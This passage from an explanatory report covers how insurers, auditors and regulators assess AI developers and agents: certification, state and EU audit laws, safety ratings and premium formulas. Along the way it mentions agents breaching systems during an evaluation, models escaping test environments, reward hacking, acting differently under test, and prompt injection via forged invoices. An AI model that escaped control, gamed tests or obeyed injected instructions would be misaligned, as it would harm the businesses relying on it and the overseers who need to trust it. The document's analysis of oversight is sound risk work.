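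Zeltser mainly criticizes AIUC for writing the standard, running the technical tests, issuing the certificates and selling the insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step, and compares it with credit-rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rate. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent fails.

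The reply is somewhat persuasive, but its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. In an invented example, AIUC would earn $100,000 in fees for certifying a doubtful agent, whose weaknesses would add $150,000 in expected claims that the premium doesn't cover. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would lose $50,000 by issuing the certificate. If partner insurers paid 80% of them, AIUC's share would be $30,000 and it would gain $70,000. If the vendor bought no insurance, AIUC would keep the whole fee and risk only its reputation. Goldman reported in 2025 that AIUC was working with insurance partners it would not name. A buyer can ask AIUC what share of each claim it pays, how many certified companies are insured through it, and how many applicants have failed.

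Endorsements from other bodies are weaker evidence than they seem. In July 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance began showing AIUC-1 certification in its public STAR Registry, which already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) also lists the Alliance among the contributors to AIUC-1, so the certification's appearance in the registry is not a second, independent check. The registry also shows which standards a company claims to follow, so readers have to separate those claims from the certificates.

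A more promising development came in October, when the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2 reports, joined AIUC in offering a new assurance certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). If the AICPA took over accrediting auditors, AIUC would lose one of its conflicting roles. About two weeks after the announcement, however, Sensiba still referred to AIUC as the accrediting body.

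AIUC discloses its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that reliance on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". For an insurer, this is a form of accumulation risk. If AIUC's tests miss a weakness, every agent with that weakness may pass, and an insurer that gave them all a discount would have underpriced them all at once.

### Questions to put to any certificate

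A certificate also becomes less useful as the product changes. If a vendor updates its agent every 30 days and AIUC tests it every 91 days, starting on the day of an update, the tested version runs for only 30 of the 91 days, or about a third of the time. With annual tests, the share falls to about 8%. Trout and colleagues note that lapsed or misrepresented certification can also lead to disputes over cover in cyber policies.

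An assessor can rarely settle these points from the certificate alone. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, companies that pass AIUC-1 receive a full audit report with test results, so an assessor can ask for that report. Zeltser advises buyers to request the latest quarterly results too, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

| Question | Useful answer | Answer that should worry an assessor |
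|---|---|---|
| Which system? | A named model or agent, with its tools, permissions and data sources | "The agent" or "our AI platform" |
| Which version? | The versions of the model, the software and the standard, with a list of changes since | Nobody knows which model ran during the tests |
| Which tests? | The number and type of tests, the pass mark, every failure and every retest | A list of policies, or "passed" without figures |
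| What date? | The dates of the last audit and last retest, and the expiry date | Only the year of the first certificate |
| What exclusions? | A list of the models, sites and optional controls outside the certificate | No list, or no reason for leaving out internal models |
| Who accredited the certifier? | A body that neither owns the standard nor sells anything to the company | The certifier has no accreditation, or the standard's owner granted it |

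## Laws that require or reward independent checks

The certificates described so far are voluntary. Some laws, however, require developers to undergo an outside check or offer them an advantage if they volunteer for one. Assessors need to know these laws because they determine what evidence will exist, when, and who may read it.

Most of the laws began by requiring disclosure. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act as rules that make developers assess their own risks and publish the results. Illinois has added a requirement for independent verification.

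The three states now use much the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large frontier developer is a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York had planned a different test, but an amendment replaced it with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

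The table's Illinois row is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) contain the enacted texts of the two newer California laws.

| Measure | Who is covered | What they must disclose or have audited | Who checks | From | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act and with the developer's own safety framework, plus internal controls | An auditor the developer hires | January 2028 | The public and the state, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
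| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety framework, transparency reports, serious incidents | No compulsory outside check | January 2026 | The public; incident reports go to the state | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Safety framework, transparency reports, serious incidents | No compulsory outside check; a new state office oversees the law | January 2027 | The public; incident reports go to the state | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
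| California SB 813 | Auditors who want state designation | The auditor's competence, methods and independence | A state agency | Criteria due by January 2028 | The agency and legislature, through yearly reports on methods | Loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law | The auditor's registration, independence and reporting | A state agency | January 2029 | The client gets the audit; the public sees the register | Removal and referral to the Attorney General |
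| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Model tests, risk assessments, security, serious incidents | The provider; outside evaluators too if it signed the code | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Mainly the EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The audit that Illinois requires

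Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois requires an outside audit, unlike California and New York. Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required an audit, but the final version dropped the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

The Illinois auditor must decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The auditor can read unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, along with other material the auditor reasonably needs. The developer may require the auditor to read these documents on site without taking notes.

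Those duties include following the developer's own safety framework, a published document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Illinois lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the risk that models used internally will evade human oversight, but lets the developer set its own thresholds. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to halt training after a single escape from the test environment, and another promises to halt after five. If each has three escapes and continues training, the first has broken its own rule and may fail its audit, while the second passes with the same record. An assessor should therefore read the framework before the audit report and check for recent changes. The developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

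The framework also covers only catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. This excludes most of the exposure list, including copyright claims, a deleted customer database and a single death linked to a chatbot.

The Act has few rules on auditor independence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the Act doesn't provide for random assignment or a second team to repeat the work. It even lacks the three-year limit on keeping the same auditor that applied under Gujarat's old system.

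The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also get the redacted copy, and the Act allows redactions even when they ask for access to the report. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. It must also keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, so an insurer can ask to read it before offering a policy.

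The penalties alone are too small to be much of a deterrent. A developer that skipped its first audit might pay no more in penalties than an AAL-2 audit would have cost, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties. Developers will probably comply anyway, because a public refusal would alarm customers and investors.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

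The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. In Illinois, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only at the scale described above. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives matching language on loss of control for New York.

In 2028, a developer could suffer a breach like the one OpenAI had in July, report nothing to Illinois and still comply with the law. There are no reports that anyone was hurt in OpenAI's breach, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. Under the Illinois wording, it would count only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's own controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and lawyers could argue that either way. An underwriter who wants to be told about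 such breaches has to write that requirement into the policy.

### What SB 813 offers a developer that volunteers

California instead rewards developers that choose to be checked. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), private auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, as the source of the bill.

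The reward for independent checks shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. An early draft made certification by a state-approved body an affirmative defense, so a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could overturn with evidence. The enacted law contains neither provision and instead treats an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

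That clause depends on whether someone performed an audit, not on whether the developer passed. A claimant could presumably show the jury the auditor's criticisms. The clause also doesn't expressly require the auditor to be a designated IVO. American courts already consider industry practice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care, so the clause may change little. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, and failing to follow one of its standards does not by itself make a developer liable.

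The scope of a covered audit also narrowed. An earlier 2026 draft included assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as well as checks on compliance with state law, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted definition covers only the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

AB 1405 uses the same definition, so a red team that only tests a model's abilities probably won't have to register. For audits within its scope, it usefully requires the report to list what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. Licensed accountants can meet their profession's reporting standards instead.

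AB 1405 is also stricter than the Illinois law on conflicts of interest. It bars auditors with any business relationship likely to impair their independence, while the Illinois rule covers only financial interests. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic and owns the evaluator Faculty, might satisfy the Illinois rule but not California's.

### Would a bigger reward work better?

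Suppose a developer expects one $200 million lawsuit a year and has a 50% chance of losing it, so its expected cost is $100 million a year. An audit costs $2 million. (These figures are invented.) If certification were a complete defense, it would save the developer that $100 million a year. Every developer would want it, and careless ones would have the most reason to look for a lenient certifier.

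Now suppose a clean audit only lowers the chance of losing to 45%, which saves $10 million. If the audit records a serious weakness and the developer doesn't fix it, the chance rises to 70%, which costs $40 million. The developer gains from the audit only if it thinks the chance of that second outcome is below 16%. A weak reward therefore attracts companies that expect to do well or intend to fix what the auditor finds, while the companies most in need of an audit stay away. The Illinois law covers those companies, but they can aim for the shallowest audit it allows.

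A fair argument for the reward design is that specialist verifiers may update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a statute. SB 813 also lets the state suspend an IVO for conflicts of interest or for failing to follow appropriate standards. But it requires the working groups that advise on those standards to include engineers from competing AI companies, so companies will have a say in the tests they may later face. The groups also include safety experts.

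A weak standard is more dangerous when the law strongly rewards certification under it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though the industry had no general custom of carrying them. If a certificate based on industry custom had been a complete defense, the tug owners would have won, the barge owners would have borne the loss, and other tug owners would have had less reason to buy radios. California was right to drop the defense, though the remaining provisions give developers little reason to volunteer for independent checks.

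### Europe's mixture of duty and reward

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct tests, including adversarial ones, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. It doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor, but Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or to its source code.

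Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the code of practice must also have their models evaluated by outsiders. A signatory can skip this if it can't find qualified evaluators or if the model is about as safe as one already assessed. A company that can't find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In return, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, and under Article 101 the Commission must consider commitments made under the code when it sets a fine.

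European fines could also be large. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion, more than 300 times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. Signatories send their detailed model reports to the AI Office, and the public may see only summaries, but an insurer can ask the developer for a copy of the detailed report.

### The White House Accord

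On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that describes four layers of control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that companies would monitor models during training and deployment, partly to stop them hacking or gaining unintended access to systems, and that an internal team would check that this monitoring works. The other two layers are an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee.

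The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but its wording is that companies "should" adopt the controls, Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. The Accord also leaves open the possibility of turning its recommendations into law.

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators are weak evidence that the Accord changed anything, because OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit evaluators before they signed it. It would be stronger evidence if the other four signatories could each name an auditor and the members of their board committee.

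The Illinois Act, which takes effect in January 2027, could give the Accord a little legal force. The Act prohibits a developer from making misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. A false claim to have the Accord's controls may be such a statement.

According to Hindustan Times, David Sacks thought insurance could help enforce the Accord, because an insurer could sometimes deny directors-and-officers (D&O) cover over a safety problem reported internally under the agreement. In a hypothetical case, a developer's internal team tells the board committee in April that agents keep exceeding their permissions. The company renews its D&O policy in June without mentioning this. In September an agent causes a serious breach, the share price falls, and shareholders sue. The insurer could argue that the directors hid a known problem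 and refuse to pay their legal costs.

The threat has limited force because many D&O policies protect directors who didn't know what a colleague knew, and a solvent company can usually reimburse its directors itself. An insurer could make cover depend on what the committee did about a report, for example whether it responded within 30 days. Directors would then gain nothing from not being told, and managers would have less incentive to keep problems out of writing. Illinois will also make it harder for directors to claim they didn't know, because it requires large developers to share staff members' anonymous safety disclosures with officers and directors at least every quarter, except with anyone accused in the disclosure.

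### What an assessor can infer from compliance

Failing an audit is stronger evidence about a developer than passing one. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 95% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones pass the Illinois audit. A pass raises the chance that a developer is careful from 50% to only 54%, but a failure lowers it to 20%. These figures are again invented, but a failure will shift the estimate more than a pass whenever most companies pass.

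A developer that passes has at least written a framework and let an outsider compare it with what the company did. An assessor can't infer from that that the framework is strict, the models are safe or no serious breach occurred. The Illinois Act creates no new right for injured people to sue, but it leaves their existing rights intact, so a compliant developer can still lose a negligence case. A fall in share value doesn't count towards the Act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic incident, so shareholders could lose far more than that in an incident that doesn't qualify.

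Insurers and investors making decisions in 2027 may have no audit report under the Illinois Act to consult. Developers don't have to start hiring auditors until January 2028, so the first report may not appear until well into that year. Federal law could also override the state laws before then, a possibility that Davis Wright Tremaine was already discussing in December 2025. Until audit reports are available, an assessor can compare successive versions of a developer's framework. An assessor can also ask the developer for the summaries of internal-use risks that it sends to state regulators. The request has to go to the developer because Illinois exempts those summaries, incident reports and unredacted audits from its freedom-of-information law.

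## Scoring and rating developers

An underwriter comparing several developers may have a safety framework, an incident log, an audit report and a certificate for each. Combining these into a score makes the developers easier to compare, but the choices made in scoring can reverse the ranking.

### Turning mixed evidence into a grade

To score a developer, an assessor decides which indicators to measure, how to convert the evidence on each into a number, and how much weight to give each one. The assessor then sets minimum conditions that a company must meet however well it does elsewhere, and states how far off the numbers could be.

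The second decision is easier to defend if the assessor writes down in advance what each number means. On containment, for instance, a developer might get 20 if it has a sealed environment that nobody has attacked, 50 if its own strongest models have tried and failed to escape, and 70 if outsiders have repeated the test with the monitor switched off.

The scores below are invented.

| Developer | Disclosure | Governance | Testing | Containment | Average |
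|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 20 | 72.5 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With equal weights, A scores higher than B. A point on any indicator adds the same amount to the average, so A's good documents make up for its poor containment, even though documents can't stop an agent that has escaped. If the assessor requires a score of at least 50 on containment, A fails and B passes.

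The ranking also depends on small changes in the weights. If containment has weight w and the other three indicators share the rest equally, A scores 90 − 70w while B stays at 70. B overtakes A once w exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Equal weights put w at 25%, and few assessors could justify choosing 25% over 30%.

Suppose also that each score could be wrong by five points either way. A's average then lies between 67.5 and 77.5 and B's between 65 and 75, so the assessor can't tell which is better. But A's containment score is at most 25, so A still fails the minimum.

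A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores together and takes the fourth root, is a compromise. It lowers the result when the scores are uneven, giving A about 62. But A could match B's overall score by raising its containment score to 33, which is still far below the minimum.

Companies will look for the easiest points to gain. B could overtake A on the simple average by raising its disclosure score from 70 to 81, perhaps with a few weeks of writing and no change to its systems. A minimum is harder to get around with paperwork, but it encourages companies to aim for exactly 50, much as the pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit. The containment score should therefore come from tests that the developer doesn't run itself.

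### What the public ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the public ratings. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains that matched their expertise and chose how to weight the indicators within each. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

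The reviewers worked from public documents, press reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey of the companies. The institute couldn't verify what the companies said and assumed their official reports were truthful.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also supplies evidence and is itself an indicator. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. An insurer can learn little about expected losses from either indicator.

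SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates only companies' published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its 65 weighted criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion has a seven-step scale from 0% to 100%, and saying the company "will" do something scores higher than saying it "may consider" it. Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them. The paper explains every score. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a mixture of As and Fs.

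The table adds scores from AI Lab Watch (2025), a tracker that covers companies' safety research as well as their tests and policies. Dashes mark companies that a rating didn't cover.

| Developer | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI paper | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | 20% | 21% |
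| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 21% | 5% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | – | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | – | – |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 16% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | – | 1% |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | – | – |

Small differences in these columns mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The index's scorecard gives the company a C, but one passage of the full report calls it a C+. If one reviewer had raised one domain grade from a C to a B, OpenAI would probably have reached 2.3.

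Readers also need a standard of comparison to interpret the SaferAI scores. The median was 18%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 51%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues concede that low scores may be natural in a young industry. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

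### How much of the grade concerns control

Anthropic's C+ is a poor guide for investors to how well it controls its models, because only one of the index's 37 indicators deals directly with detecting and preventing misbehaviour by models in internal use. That indicator is one of four in the existential-safety domain, so it would make up about 4% of the overall grade if reviewers weighted those four equally. Other domains touch on the subject, but the index can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this.

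Anthropic's C+ is an average that includes a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, a less extreme version of developer A's profile. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, so all nine would fail if the Future of Life Institute required at least a C in every domain. That minimum would not help rank developers, but an insurer deciding whether to cover any of them might learn more from it than from the averages.

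The grades are also out of date. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI scored highest in the risk assessment domain, partly because it ran a broad range of evaluations, and the breach began in one of its evaluations. The index did include one relevant weakness. OpenAI indicated that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

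### Why the rankings differ

The three ratings mostly agree. All three rank Anthropic first and, among the five companies they all cover, xAI last. AI Lab Watch ranks Google DeepMind above OpenAI, while the SaferAI paper ranks Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind.

Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's lead to the wording of the frameworks. Meta describes specific scenarios in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe and makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". It does better in the other two ratings, which also credit published research and testing.

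Weights don't explain much of the disagreement. AI Lab Watch publishes its weights, which range from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. Weighting its seven categories equally would give Anthropic about 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, and would not change their order.

The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch ratings broadly agree, but an assessor shouldn't count them as three separate confirmations. The Institute took its safety-framework indicators and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research. A mistake in either source could therefore affect both that source's rating and the Institute's.

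### Paperwork and performance

A rating built on documents can improve while a company's commitments weaken. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave Anthropic's safety framework a C in July 2025, and the grade had risen to a B- by July 2026. In between, Anthropic replaced the framework and dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't implement the required safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards and began publishing risk reports. One of the index's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the reviewers also judged the framework the most detailed of the nine companies'. The extra detail may have outweighed the lost commitment in the grade. For an insurer, the commitment could matter more, because a pause limits the loss once a test has failed.

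The SaferAI paper scored the May 2025 version of the framework, which still contained the commitment. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so anyone relying on them should check the current score and which version it covers.

Companies may also fail to do what their documents promise. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document much like a system card), although it had committed to sharing test results. Its draft framework set specific danger thresholds, but the final version left them out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft thresholds on cyberattack tests. Stelling and colleagues report all this but still score the framework as written, as their method requires. They also acknowledge that a company can earn points for setting thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model.

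Some indexes explicitly measure only disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, awards a point for disclosing the name of the company's web crawler and how websites can block it. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the index's 2025 edition, against an average of 40, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). An assessor could use that result to score disclosure but not containment.

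Tests of the models themselves can give a very different picture. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time.

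One Google model had one of the worst results on the first test, and another had the best on the second. A single grade for the company would hide this from an underwriter, whose customer might be using either model. The tracker's reward-hacking test also has only 25 scenarios, a model may recognise them as tests, and the results don't show whether a developer could stop a model that misbehaved.

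### Credit and ESG ratings

Investors already have credit ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, but these are opinions on whether a borrower will repay its debts, with no separate grade for safety or controllability. Safety affects the rating only as far as the agency expects it to affect repayment, and the effect is sometimes the opposite of what a safety assessor would want. A pause for safety could lower a careful developer's rating. A less careful developer with large cash reserves could keep a strong rating even after a breach that injured many outsiders.

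The rated company may also be much larger than the AI developer. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose creditworthiness depends heavily on advertising. The Moody's Analytics report on liability mentioned earlier comes from a sister business of the rating agency, so it isn't a credit rating of any developer.

MSCI, a large provider of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, rates how well a company manages ESG risks that could affect its finances, relative to others in its industry, on a scale from AAA to CCC. The rating could cover loss of control over an AI system under broad headings such as governance or data security, but harm to outsiders would count only if it threatened to cost the company money. Fitch's ESG relevance scores, from 1 to 5, are easy to misread, because a high score means that an issue affected the credit rating, not that the company handled it well.

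An investor can check the agency's published reasons for a rating. If they don't mention containment, the investor shouldn't assume that the analysts examined it.

### Rating schedules that insurers use

Trout and colleagues want the insurance industry to develop a rating schedule for AI agents, modelled on one for fire protection. The Insurance Services Office, the part of Verisk that publishes the generative-AI exclusions, grades American communities under its Fire Suppression Rating Schedule. A community can earn up to 105.5 points: 50 for the fire department, 40 for the water supply, 10 for emergency communications and 5.5 for efforts to prevent fires, such as safety education. The total determines the community's class, from 1 (the best) to 10, which insurers can use to help price property insurance.

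Under the schedule, a fire department must meet basic requirements for equipment, training and staffing before its community can get any class better than 10. The schedule also penalises imbalance, because a good fire crew can't do much without water. It subtracts half the difference between the water-supply points and 80% of the fire-department points. Suppose a town earns 45 points for its fire department, 12 for water, 9 for communications and 4 for prevention, a total of 70. Eighty per cent of 45 is 36, which is 24 more than the water score, so the town loses 12 points. Its total drops to 58, which moves it from class 3 to class 5.

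An AI schedule could treat testing and containment in the same way. If each of the four indicators in the earlier example were worth 25 points, A would have 22.5 for testing and 5 for containment. Subtracting half the gap between these scores would reduce A's total from 72.5 to 63.75, while B would stay at 70. This penalty is less severe than a minimum, and an assessor could use both.

The Building Code Effectiveness Grading Schedule, from the same office, grades how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. The office introduced it after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when weak enforcement made the damage worse. It awards up to 54 points for administering the codes, which includes staff training, and up to 23 each for reviewing plans and inspecting buildings. The resulting class applies to buildings completed in the year of the grading or later, so a town that tightens its inspections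 doesn't improve the grade of its old houses. A developer's grade, like an audit's conclusion, should cover only the versions the assessor examined.

Two other features of the fire grades would carry over well to rating AI developers. Inspectors rely partly on physical checks, such as measuring the flow of water from hydrants, and an assessor of AI developers could similarly time a real shutdown. Insurers also pay for the grades, so the office has less reason to please a town than credit rating agencies had, before 2008, to please the bond issuers who paid them.

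Other features depend on conditions that AI lacks. A hydrant delivers the same water with or without an inspector present, but a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. A town's water supply also changes slowly, while a developer may release several models in a year.

### The missing loss data

Insurers can check whether towns with better fire grades have fewer fires per house. Suppose 10,000 houses in well-graded towns had 20 fires in a year and 10,000 in badly graded towns had 40. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. If the grades didn't predict fires, insurers would notice within a few years and could change the weights.

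Now suppose, again with invented figures, that three of six frontier developers have good grades and the other three have bad grades. Each well-graded developer has a 2% chance of a catastrophic loss each year, and each badly graded one has a 4% chance. Over ten years, the expected number of losses is 0.6 in the first group and 1.2 in the second. Even though the grades are correct, the badly graded group has only about a 51% chance of having more losses than the other group. After a decade, insurers would know almost nothing about whether the weights were right, and the developers would have replaced their models many times.

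The proposal by Trout and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it concerns agents, which thousands of businesses use, so insurers could collect many small claims and compare them with the grades. But they also warn that models based on past losses will lag behind the technology. The performance tests they recommend for setting premiums would be quicker to update, but these tests don't prove that better results lead to smaller claims.

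Near misses could provide a faster check on developers. If developers with high containment scores had fewer escapes per million agent tasks, that would be some evidence for the weight given to containment. The comparison would be fair only if every developer's monitors were equally good at detecting escapes.

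## Setting the price and terms of a policy

A rating helps an underwriter compare applicants, but it doesn't help decide what to charge them or which losses to exclude. In a hypothetical case, a payments company uses AI agents to check and pay suppliers' invoices. The agents run on a frontier developer's model and complete 2 million tasks a year. The company wants cover for its agents' mistaken payments and for any lawsuits that follow.

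### From application to quote

The underwriter first decides how much scrutiny the application needs, a step called triage. If the agents only recommended payments to a clerk, a short form might be enough. These agents send the money themselves, so she needs to look more closely. She could also reject the application at this stage, for instance if the company can't say which model its agents use.

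She first asks about the agents' autonomy: how often a person steps in, whether the agents work alone or with other agents, and how open-ended their job is. An agent told to "pay invoices that match a purchase order" is much easier to insure than one told to "manage our suppliers".

Trout and colleagues cite a "rule of two" for permissions, under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: handling material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The invoice agents have all three, so a forged invoice with hidden instructions could make them send money to a thief. The company could have one agent read invoices without access to bank accounts and another pay a fixed list of suppliers without seeing the invoices' text.

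The underwriter also asks how often human reviewers overrule the agents. If the reviewers approved 10,000 payments and rejected none, the agents may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking the payments. The company could find out by adding 50 false invoices to the queue without telling the reviewers and counting how many they catch.

Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful information is about the staff responsible for AI risk, including their powers, their track record and whether they can explain the main safeguards. A good question for the person in charge is whether they have ever stopped an AI agent against a manager's wishes.

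Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so the underwriter needs tests as well. Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI*, a white paper from the GPT-4 era, recommends tying each test to one specified task and using a representative sample of the inputs the system will face. For the invoice agents, the sample would include duplicates, forgeries and invoices in foreign currencies.

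### The pricing formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the price:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − margin)

| Term | Value here | Where the number comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | $50,000 per loss | Past claims, including similar human errors | An average hides rare, very large losses |
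| Probability | 1 in 100,000 tasks | Performance tests | Depends on how many trials there were and how realistic |
| Exposure | 2 million tasks a year | Usage records | Use can grow quickly after the policy starts |
| System factor | 0.85 | The company's safeguards and staff | Mostly judgement |
| Sector factor | 1.3 | The legal and financial stakes in the sector | Mostly judgement |
| Accumulation loading | 1.5 | How many of the insurer's customers could fail together | Very little data |
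| Margin | 0.30 | The insurer's own target | Doesn't measure risk |

At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, 2 million tasks a year produce 20 losses. At $50,000 each, the expected loss is $1 million. The three factors raise this to about $1.66 million, and dividing by 0.70 gives a premium of about $2.37 million, or $1.18 per task. The 30% margin is labelled as profit, but the formula has no separate term for expenses, so the margin would also have to cover staff and brokers.

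Severity is the easiest risk term to estimate from existing data, because a mistaken payment costs about the same whether an agent or a clerk makes it. Trout and colleagues also use red teaming to estimate the worst case. But a red team only shows how much money it managed to extract, so a payment limit enforced by the company's bank is a more reliable cap.

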